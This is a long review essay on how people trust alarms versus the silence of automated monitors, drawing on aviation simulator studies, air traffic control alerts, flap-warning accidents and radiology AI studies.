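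In this experiment, a missing alert about a dangerous medicine was always a software failure. Some newer systems, however, withhold alerts deliberately. *When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial, describes AI that screens prescriptions and suppresses the alerts it rates as low risk. It warns that pharmacists may treat an order as confirmed when no alert interrupts it.

### What can create or hide an asymmetry

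The control cases and the monitored cases need the same base rate. People need less evidence to report a problem when problems are common, so a change in base rate moves the cutoff even if the monitor has no effect. Fatigue and practice can also move it. Any such drift pushes the two scores in opposite directions, because the control cutoff is added in one and subtracted in the other. If true compliance and true reliance are both 0.7, and every cutoff in the monitored session drifts up by 0.2, the investigator will measure a compliance of 0.5 and a reliance of 0.9. Alternating blocks with and without the monitor, as in the digit search, guards against some of this drift.

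Floor and ceiling effects distort percentages, as the prescribing figures show, and they distort cutoffs too, though less. A person who catches every flagged problem has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The analyst then has to substitute a slightly lower rate, and the choice of rate affects the score. This happens most often when one kind of case is scarce. An accurate monitor leaves few real problems among its all-clears and few harmless cases among its alarms, so deference is harder to measure when the monitor is more accurate.

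Feedback changes how far people defer. In the bar-sorting experiment, students using the better monitor had an average compliance of 1.1 and reliance of 1.2 when they learned the result of each decision, and 0.8 and 0.6 when they did not. By the formula, both should be about 1.2. Wiczorek and Meyer still judge that even the students with feedback used the monitor too little, because student and monitor together had a d′ of 2.5, while the monitor alone had 2.6. The students' averages can be close to the formula's values and their use of the monitor still too low if they looked less carefully at the bars when they had a cue, or if some deferred far too much and others far too little. Few real jobs provide such feedback, and false alarms are usually easier to discover than misses.

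If one signal takes more effort to verify than the other, that difference can look like a difference in trust. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer deducted the same number of points for checking either signal. Seventy-two students saw each set of nine digits for one second and could give up two points to see it again, with ten points at stake on the answer. They took a second look more often after a "no target" cue than after a "target" cue, even when the positive and negative predictive values were both 0.8. The difference was larger when the instructions described the task as cancer screening.

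That is the reverse of checking alarms and accepting all-clears, and Wiczorek and Meyer interpret it as reluctance to miss a target. A simpler possible explanation is that students who have spotted a 3 have no reason to look again, while those who haven't may have overlooked one, with or without a cue. The number of second looks students took when there were no cues would help decide between these explanations, but the study does not report it.

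People may also check because they are about to contradict the machine, whether it has given an alarm or an all-clear. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, gave one group cues that were 90% correct and another group cues that were 10% correct. The first group could be right nine times in ten by following the cues, and the second by doing the opposite. Both faced the same uncertainty, yet only the second group put much effort into checking. Where most alarms are false and nearly all all-clears are true, a sensible person will usually contradict the alarms and accept the all-clears. She may then check alarms far more often, even if the type of signal does not itself affect her checking.

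Asking people how much they trust a monitor avoids all this measurement, but their answers are a poor guide to what they do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had correlated trust with dependence and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave trust questionnaires to 17 military aviators who could hand parts of a simulated flight task to automation. Their answers did not predict how much they used the automation, but their workload and the type of task did. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's scores changed with an aid's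 reliability, but their trust ratings did not.

A single trust rating also combines the two directions. In the bar-sorting experiment, the trust ratings students gave the monitor after training correlated modestly with their later reliance (0.31) but not significantly with their compliance.

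## Aviation: false alarms are noticed, missed warnings usually are not

A pilot who acts on a false fire warning soon learns that there was no fire. But if a monitor misses an engine fault that clears by itself, or that a mechanic repairs that night, the pilot may never hear of it. People who judge a monitor by its mistakes therefore see more false alarms than misses. With use, they should come to trust its alarms less but continue to trust its silence. This could explain why people might check alarms but accept all-clears. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation in flight simulators and control rooms.

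### How checking less hides misses

Suppose that in a year a cockpit monitor raises 40 alarms, 20 of them false, and gives 960 all-clears, 20 of them wrong. The pilot checks the instruments after every alarm and finds all 20 false ones. She checks them after only one all-clear in ten, so she finds about two of the 20 wrong ones. If she counts every unchecked all-clear as correct, she will conclude that about 0.2% of all-clears are wrong, when the true figure is about 2%.

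Two of the 96 all-clears she checked were wrong, about 2%, so she has the information to do better. To use it, she has to remember how often she checked and found nothing. Her mistake can also reinforce itself. If she starts checking only one all-clear in twenty, she will find about one miss a year, which will seem to confirm that she can safely check less.

Something similar can happen with alarms. After many false alarms, people may respond late or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry-wolf effect". A pilot who has stopped looking into alarms no longer finds out which were true. But she still has to dismiss each alarm as it sounds, whereas accepting an all-clear requires no decision.

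If this explanation is right, people who find out about misses should trust silence less. In the experiment by Gérard and Manzey described earlier, a few misses cut reliance by about a quarter.

### Drone pilots who knew which errors to expect

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots flew to targets and reported on them, searched a camera picture for small camouflaged objects, and watched a set of gauges for system failures, of which there were ten in all. One group had no automated monitor for the gauges, and another had a perfect one that announced every failure aloud. The third group's monitor gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

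| Measure | No monitor | Perfect monitor | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Camouflaged objects found, when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Wickens and colleagues measured delays from the alarm, or from the failure itself for pilots with no monitor. Pilots whose monitor gave mostly false alarms took nearly four times as long to look at the gauges as pilots with the perfect monitor. After looking, they also took about seven seconds longer to respond, which the researchers attribute to confirming that the alarm was true. Pilots whose monitor mostly missed failures looked as promptly after an alarm as those with the perfect monitor. When there was no alarm,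 they spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no monitor.

Despite that extra watching, they detected far fewer failures in busy periods than the unaided pilots did. The watching may have led them to find fewer camouflaged objects, although the differences in that row were only marginally significant. All of these percentages are imprecise because each group had only about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot.

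These pilots did not take silence as an all-clear, but they had little chance of remaining unaware of misses. The researchers had told each group whether to expect mainly false alarms or mainly misses, and whenever a pilot overlooked a failure for 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and a loud signal sounded. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they know that silence is unreliable, but not whether they would have discovered this themselves.

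Pilots whose monitor gave mostly false alarms also watched the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect monitor. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots distrust the monitor in general, even when it was silent. But that monitor missed one failure in ten, so some extra watching was sensible.

### Whether false alarms reduce trust in silence

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) built a monitor that never missed anything so they could test whether false alarms alone reduce reliance. An earlier drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens had suggested that misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance. But its pilots had encountered only two or three errors of the more common type, compared with 32 for the students in the new experiment.

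Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge. They had to read the gauge and do mental arithmetic to tell whether it was out of range. Forty of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group had no automated monitor, and another had a perfect one. A third group's monitor announced every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and a red or green flash after each trial showed them whether they had been right.

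| Measure | Perfect monitor | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct (PPV) | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| All-clears that were correct (NPV) | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Correct alarms followed | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms followed | none occurred | 35% | none occurred |
| Correct all-clears followed | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Wrong all-clears followed | none occurred | none occurred | 5% |
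| Time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose monitor missed most failures still responded to its alarms immediately, and they were right to, because those alarms were always correct. These students also found 95% of the failures the monitor missed. False alarms made students slower to respond to true alarms than students without a monitor, who took 0.91 seconds.

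The effect on reliance is harder to interpret. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students tracked the target at the start of each trial, before any alarm or failure. Students with the false-alarm monitor could have ignored the gauge then, because their monitor never missed a failure, but their tracking error averaged 243. The groups with a perfect monitor and with no monitor both averaged below 135. The group with the miss-prone monitor averaged 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group's average. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

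Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. False alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so they may lower trust in the whole monitor. The alarms may also have disrupted the tracking by interrupting it so often. Or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge an alarm quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because these students responded slowly, but students who prepared for an alarm could still have been slow if they then double-checked it. The students also had good reason to prepare, since this monitor raised an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials.

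The table gives further reason for doubt, because students with the false-alarm monitor accepted 92% of its all-clears, almost the same share as students with the perfect monitor. Their final answers when the monitor was silent barely differed, even if they paid more attention before answering. An experiment in which alarms were rare but mostly false would distinguish distrust of silence from preparation for the next alarm.

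Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce reliance. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 participants completed a simulated flight with a signalling system that was either 60% or 90% reliable. The rate of false alarms affected their compliance but not their reliance. The effect may also depend on the apparent stakes. In Wiczorek and Meyer's digit-search experiment, describing the task as cancer screening led students whose monitor was prone to false alarms to take more second looks, but it made little difference to students with the other monitors.

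In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots could do better at another task when their monitor gave more false alarms. Twelve student pilots tracked a moving target while a monitor warned of approaching aircraft, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Another twelve had a monitor that gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group tracked the target more accurately, with an average error of 245 against 274, and was much better at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), but responded later in some conditions.

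Meyer's analysis predicts the better tracking, because users have less to watch for during silence when a monitor misses less. The two experiments used different pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved as much as it did. They also caution against applying the result to monitors with much less accurate alarms. About 70% of the alarms in the second experiment were true, compared with 56% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Accepting more false alarms to avoid misses may therefore help at first, but do harm once the alarms become too unreliable to be worth an interruption.

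### When nobody points out the misses

In an experiment that Skitka describes in her report to NASA, eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automatic aid that announced events and told them what to do. If a gauge went out of range and the student did not respond, the gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so a student who had overlooked the event might never know.

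The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Since both groups faced the same events, the difference is good evidence that people searched less when they had the aid. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.

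These results don't establish that hidden misses produce reliance and visible ones prevent it, because the miss rates also differed. This aid missed only 6% of events, whereas the miss-prone monitor of Dixon and colleagues missed 80% of failures, so the students had much less reason to watch for misses. The students also overlooked problems even though they thought on average that the aid had failed to announce about 19% of events, three times the true figure. If people overlook problems because they have seen too few misses, they should think the aid more reliable than it is. At least some reliance must therefore come from how people divide their attention rather than from a mistaken belief about the monitor.

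The same students followed the aid's false instructions more often than they overlooked events it missed. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Skitka did not count how often students without the aid made the same responses, but they probably seldom reset a gauge that was in its safe range. So false alarms seem to have changed behaviour more than the aid's silence did, as in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

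This result also limits the claim that false alarms are soon exposed. In the simulation, a student could press the button, see nothing go wrong and move on without learning that the instruction had been false. People discover that an alarm was false only if they check it or if acting on it has a noticeable result. A pilot who lands because of a false fire warning will find out from the mechanics, but a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman may not learn that she was healthy.

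Skitka tested several remedies with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, they overlooked 1.85 of the six events the machine missed and followed 3.25 of its six false instructions. Neither working in pairs nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction helped. Training students about both kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they overlooked just as many of the events the machine missed. One possible reason is that seeing an instruction can remind people of their training, and no instruction appears when the machine misses an event.

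Professional pilots can make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in trials with pilots by Skitka and her colleagues, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message on the cockpit display. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

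Aviation Today also describes a separate study that compared equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition with paper checklists. In that study, 75% of crews with the automatic equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The paper-checklist group provides a baseline that the trials with the false message lacked, and the difference between the groups suggests that the automatic equipment accounts for most of the shutdowns among crews who used it.

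### Rarer misses are harder to catch

If people adjust to the misses they encounter, they should catch the smallest share when misses are rare. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that found this. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system detected and corrected failures on several displays. The system was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable it was, the less participants watched the displays, the fewer of its misses they found, and the longer they took to find them. This pattern persisted over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

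This need not make the more reliable system worse. Suppose reliability means the share of failures the system catches. If a person caught 90% of the failures the 87% system missed, the two together would catch 98.7%. The 99.7% system would still do better, even if its user caught none of its misses. Onnasch and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's review of 22 studies, in which person and monitor together did better as the monitor became more reliable. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did better with no monitor.

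Other experiments suggest that people adapt quite well to how reliable a monitor is. Onnasch and colleagues tested this with 65 students, some of whom had no monitor. The monitors gave no false alarms but missed between 6% and 31% of failures. Every group with a monitor caught more failures than the group without one, and the group with the best monitor caught the most. Students with the worst monitor had to watch the gauges more closely to do this, and did worse on another task.

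People can evidently compensate for misses that are frequent enough to notice. Compensating is harder when a monitor misses one failure in several hundred, because its user may never see a miss during training and will then have little reason to expect one afterwards.

### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers work with real alarms for years, so studying them is a better test of learning than studying students in a laboratory. Their computers raise a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that no action was needed for 62% of conflict alerts in American centres that handle aircraft en route, and for 44% in facilities that handle them near airports.

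The estimates rely partly on how often and when controllers responded, so an unanswered alert is more likely to count as a nuisance. The estimates therefore cannot show whether controllers were right to leave an alert unanswered.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, avoided this problem by examining the radar tracks of the aircraft involved in 497 alerts. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, so the study found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Aircraft at those facilities did not lose their required separation more often either.

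Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They were watching the same aircraft on their own screens, so they could find conflicts without the alert and quickly judge whether an alert was real. The drone pilots had to leave another demanding task to read a gauge. This may explain why false alarms delayed the drone pilots but not the controllers, though the controllers were compared across only a few facilities, which could have missed a modest effect.

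Some controllers face false-alarm rates far higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts, the last automatic warning before a possible collision, from a centre controlling high-altitude traffic in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them false. A controller there would see about two true alerts in eleven months, so she would learn from experience to expect alerts to be false. The American finding is weak evidence of how she would respond to a true one.

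Neither set of alerts can show how much controllers rely on the absence of an alert. Researchers can find false alarms by checking a list of alerts, but the list omits conflicts the computer missed. To find those, they would have to search all the radar tracks for aircraft that came too close. The controllers they study face the same difficulty, because a missed conflict produces no alert to draw their attention to it.

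### Two take-offs without a warning

When a missed warning contributes to a crash, investigators do look for it. Airliners need to extend wing panels, called flaps and slats, to get enough lift at take-off speed. If the pilots apply take-off power without extending them, a configuration warning should sound. On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, and no warning sounded. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

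The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) lists the pilots' failure to use the taxi checklist as the probable cause and the missing warning as a contributing factor. The checklist's first item required both pilots to confirm the position of the flaps and slats.

The warning had no electrical power. A light on the warning unit would have indicated an internal fault, but it was not designed to respond to a loss of power from the aircraft. The pilots therefore heard no warning, just as they would have with a working system on a correctly prepared aircraft. About 37 seconds passed between the increase in engine power and the call to raise the nose. A working warning would have sounded near the start of that time, probably early enough for the pilots to stop.

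The pilots had omitted the checklist before the warning could have sounded, so trust in its silence was not why they forgot the flaps. The NTSB attributes the omission to distraction and habit. The first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi. This time he had to listen to new airport information and check whether the aircraft could use a shorter runway, and by the time he finished, they had passed the place where he usually extended them. Both pilots may have assumed that he had already done so.

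During the take-off, the pilots might still have noticed the flap indicators, but these were outside the area that pilots normally watch at that point. The investigation of a single accident cannot show whether years of flying with a configuration warning had made these pilots less careful with checklists. The warning's failure to sound removed a defence against their mistake, but there is no evidence that it caused the mistake.

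False alarms might have contributed to the warning's failure to sound. Investigators traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker but could not tell whether it had tripped, failed to conduct, or been opened on purpose. A pilot or mechanic might have opened it to stop a nuisance warning, since it also supplied several other warnings. The cockpit recording contained no such warning in the half hour before the crash, and another pilot had heard the system announce "flaps, flaps" after the previous landing at Saginaw, but the NTSB could not rule out the possibility. If someone did open the breaker to stop a nuisance warning, they also disabled another warning, and the crew had no signal that it was off.

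On 20 August 2008, a Spanair aircraft of the same model took off from Madrid without its flaps and slats extended, and again the crew got no warning. It stalled and crashed with 172 people on board. According to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the official report, the pilots had abandoned an earlier departure because of a high temperature reading and returned for repairs. When they taxied out again an hour later, they skipped important checklist items.

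The Spanish accident commission, CIAIAC, again treated the warning's failure to sound as a contributing factor. According to Aviation Safety Network, it also found that the crew had not really checked the positions of the flaps and slats on the cockpit instruments. Much of the technical investigation in CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft* concerns a relay in the system that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground. Investigators had the relay analysed three times but could not reliably establish why the warning failed.

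A year earlier, an aircraft had taken off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and the cause was clearer in that case. According to CIAIAC's report, the configuration warning works only in ground mode, but the aircraft's systems were in flight mode while it was on the ground. The pilots found a tripped circuit breaker, which they had trouble spotting because the white band that shows when a breaker is open had turned grey from frequent handling by maintenance staff.

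A failed configuration warning is especially hard to discover in normal use. Pilots almost always extend the flaps, so a working warning and a failed one are both silent on nearly every flight. The failure matters only on the rare flight when the pilots also make a mistake.

Pilots can discover a failed alarm sooner by creating the condition that should set it off and listening for it. Some airlines added such a test before every flight after the Detroit accident, and the NTSB supported adding test procedures to checklists. It also pointed out that a test before departure would not reveal a later failure, and proposed that the unit's failure light come on when the unit loses power.

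## Radiology: how an all-clear changes the reader's search

In cancer screening, unlike in aviation, researchers can often find out what software missed when it raised no alarm. A tumour that both the software and the radiologist miss usually keeps growing until a doctor diagnoses it. Researchers can then go back to the old scan, check whether the software marked the tumour, and have other radiologists read the scan with and without the software's output.

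### Not looking, and looking without seeing

A radiologist sees fine detail only where she is looking, so she searches an image by moving her gaze around it. When the software marks a spot, she looks there early, compares it with the tissue around it, and decides whether the patient needs another test. When it marks nothing, she has no such starting point and no sign of when she has searched enough. If she believes that the software seldom misses a tumour, further searching seems less likely to find one, so she has a reason to stop early.

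If a radiologist stops searching early, she may never look at the tumour. She may also look straight at it without noticing it, or notice it and decide that it is harmless. An eye tracker can help to tell these errors apart. If her gaze never came within a degree or two of the tumour, a longer search might have found it, but if her gaze rested there for a second and she reported nothing, a longer search would probably not have helped.

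In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 looking at the region of the tumour. Their total reading time hardly changed. They shifted some attention from the rest of the breast to the suspicious regions and became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

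A narrower search does harm only when the tumour lies outside the areas the AI picks out. The averages include both scans the AI got right and scans it got wrong, so they show that radiologists look at less of the breast, but not how many tumours they miss as a result.

In a smaller experiment, radiologists searched more of the lungs when software had correctly marked a tumour. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected tumours and at least two weeks later without them. When a box was in the right place, the radiologists reached the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also spent about five seconds longer on the image, and the share of the lungs they looked at rose by about ten percentage points. Some of the extra time may be due to the order of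 the sessions, because the radiologists first saw the images with the boxes.

Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for correctly marked tumours, but they also report how often the three radiologists were right about 12 tumours on images with no box. Two did slightly better on these images in the session where other images had boxes than in the session without boxes. The third found only two of the 12, compared with eight unaided. This radiologist was also the most easily misled by false boxes, correctly passing two of 12 healthy images that had one, compared with seven of the same images unaided. With only three radiologists, one who defers heavily both to boxes and to their absence can determine the average.

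### When software marked most scans

American regulators approved the first software for marking mammograms in 1998. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019), use of such software with digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, helped by extra payments from insurers.

Radiologists' decisions in this period followed the marks closely. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared marks with recall decisions on the scans of 315 women with cancer and 861 healthy women. Readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer was marked and 15% of those whose cancer was not. Among healthy women, they recalled 7% of those with a mark somewhere on the scan and 2% of those without.

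Most of the unmarked cancers were hard to see, so these figures are weaker evidence that readers deferred to missing marks than they appear. The scans dated from 1996, and the software marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found that year but only 17% of those that doctors diagnosed later. Readers without software would probably have missed most of the same tumours. Gilbert and colleagues conclude instead that the missing marks did not mislead readers, because readers recalled 29 of the women with unmarked cancers. That conclusion also requires a comparison with unaided readers, who might have recalled 50 of these women.

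In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave the same 60 cases to 20 readers with the software's output and 19 other readers without it. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software got wrong. Where the software had failed to mark the cancer, 21% of readers with the software recognised it, compared with 46% of readers without. The researchers added the unaided group afterwards to explain the aided group's unexpected results, so differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap.

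An Italian study avoids that problem because the same people read every scan both ways. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, had 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, first alone and then, a week or two later, with the software's marks. Radiologists had originally passed all 120 as healthy, but 31 of the women developed cancer within two years. The software left 16 of these cancers unmarked. In 304 readings of those 16 each way, the radiologists suspected cancer 77 times alone and 31 times with the software.

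Ciatto and colleagues report that the software raised the share of cancer readings in which the radiologist suspected cancer from 32% to 42%. This main result leaves out the 46 suspicions that radiologists dropped when the software made no mark. They assumed that a radiologist who suspected a cancer when reading alone would still recall the woman if the software left it unmarked, because the software's makers intended people to use it that way. Marks led to 58 additional detections in 589 readings. Subtracting the 46 dropped suspicions leaves a gain of at most 12, and a detection rate of about 34%.

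Some of those 46 suspicions may have been lucky guesses. Fifteen of the 16 unmarked cancers had shown only minimal signs, and radiologists reading alone recalled women with such signs only a little more often than healthy women (22% versus 17%).

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from radiologists treating a missing mark as an all-clear. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each woman's images, and it marked 82% of the healthy women. So most of the unmarked tumours were probably on images with marks elsewhere, and the radiologists may have overlooked them while ruling out those marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation bias in medical decision making*, likewise studied cancers for which the software had put its marks in the wrong place. An unmarked tumour on an image with other marks tests the effect of an all-clear less well than an image with no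 marks.

Large evaluations in American clinics found little benefit from this software. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, Fenton and colleagues found that its use between 1998 and 2002 made radiologists less accurate overall, and an evaluation published in 2011 found more recalls but no more cancers detected. Lehman and colleagues then studied 323,973 women and, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that sensitivity in that study was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and that specificity (the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared) was nearly the same.

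These evaluations did not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones. Their totals could mean that the software had no effect, or that it helped radiologists find marked tumours but caused them to miss about as many unmarked ones, as in the Italian readings.

### Five radiologists and four false all-clears

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested false alarms and false all-clears on the same people. Six radiologists read chest X-rays from 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", and an experimenter read the label aloud.

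One of the researchers, not an AI, had chosen the 90 labels and made 12 of them wrong. Eight healthy patients had the label "Abnormal" and four patients with cancer had the label "Normal". Five of the six radiologists believed that they were evaluating several real AI programs. The sixth doubted this, so the researchers analysed only the other five.

In one of the three sessions with AI, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would not be kept on file, and in the other two they were told that the results would be kept. In the last session, images labeled abnormal also had a box around the suspicious region. The table gives the errors on the 12 images with wrong labels.

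| Session | Cancers missed (four false all-clears) | Healthy patients sent for CT (eight false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Both kinds of wrong label increased errors in every session, although the effect of false alarms in the session with boxes narrowly missed statistical significance. A general drift in the radiologists' cutoffs cannot explain this, because if they had simply become more willing to order CT scans over the months, they would have missed fewer cancers, not more.

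Whether false all-clears or false alarms had the larger effect depends on the scale. When the researchers kept the AI's results and showed no boxes, false all-clears raised errors by 30 percentage points and false alarms raised them by 35. As a share of the answers that were correct without AI, the increase was 31% for false all-clears and 71% for false alarms. On the normal-curve scale used for cutoffs, false all-clears had the larger effect, with a shift of about 1.5 compared with 1.0 for false alarms.

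The scales give different results because the two sets of images were not equally difficult. Without AI, the radiologists found nearly all of the four cancers but wrongly ordered CT scans for about half of the eight healthy patients. People who are undecided are easier to sway. The labels were also about equally trustworthy (90% of the "Normal" labels and 84% of the "Abnormal" ones were right), so there was little reason to treat them very differently.

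Five radiologists read four images, so each session had only 20readings. The rise from 2.7% to 33.0% amounts to about one missed cancer without AI and six or seven with it. If all five radiologists had missed the same especially ambiguous tumour, that image alone would account for most of the increase. The same four images had the wrong label in all three sessions with AI, so those sessions are not three separate tests. The result is good evidence that a false all-clear can lead radiologists to miss cancers they would have found alone, but very weak evidence of how often this happens.

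The four cancers also differ from those that real software misses, which tend to be hard for people to find too. A radiologist would find fewer of those unaided, so there are fewer that an all-clear could make her miss. But she may also be less sure of a faint tumour and therefore quicker to dismiss it. The experiment also had a much higher rate of cancer than a screening clinic sees, and people tend to overlook targets more often when targets are rare.

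Radiologists missed fewer of the falsely cleared cancers when abnormal labels came with boxes (20.7% against 33.0% without), although the falsely cleared images had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on images labelled abnormal and so left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images three times, so practice could also explain the difference.

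### Searching before the AI gives its answer

An all-clear from an AI can make a radiologist doubt what she found, even if she finished her search before seeing the AI's answer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), nine radiologists and nine general physicians read 312 chest X-rays, 59 of which showed cancer. They drew a box around anything suspicious, then saw the software's boxes and could change their answers.

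| Software's output | Reader's first answer | Readers who changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark on a cancer | Missed the cancer | 117 of 217 (54%) |
| False mark on a healthy image | Correctly passed the image | 35 of 190 (18%) |
| No mark on a healthy image | Wrongly suspected cancer | 53 of 163 (33%) |
| No mark on a cancer | Found the cancer | 1 of 37 (3%) |

The missing marks changed readers' minds, almost always for the better. Readers dropped a third of their mistaken suspicions and gave up only one real cancer. Real tumours probably looked more convincing than harmless shadows, so readers may have let a missing mark dismiss a weak suspicion but ignored it when they were confident. False marks did more harm, leading readers to overturn 35 correct answers.

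The radiologists had only 37 chances to give up a cancer, so the true share could still be above 10%. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the Italian study, in which more than half of the suspicions about unmarked cancers disappeared. The Italian radiologists had the marks from the start of their second reading, whereas those in the study by Ueda and colleagues had just completed a search of their own. The difference in results is what one would expect if all-clears do harm mostly by cutting the search short.

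It is not proof, because the two studies used different software and images. Readers may also have been reluctant to delete a box they had just drawn. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people search first without recording an answer. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the mammogram eye-tracking team is already comparing AI output that appears as soon as a case opens with output that radiologists have to request.

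### Modern AI and the scans it labels normal

The older software marked most scans, and its all-clears were a by-product of leaving the rest unmarked. Newer systems deliberately label a large share of scans as normal so that radiologists can spend less time on them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a system in the German screening programme. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and if either found them suspicious, the case went to a conference that decided whether to recall her.

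The AI tagged 57% of the scans as normal, and radiologists who used its viewer could see the tag in their list of cases before they opened a scan. They could also choose to see only the normal cases, for faster reading. For the 1.5% of scans that the AI rated most suspicious, the viewer had a "safety net". It gave no warning until a radiologist had read the scan and judged it healthy, then displayed the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. The safety net therefore didn't affect her first search, but the normal tag appeared early enough to shorten it.

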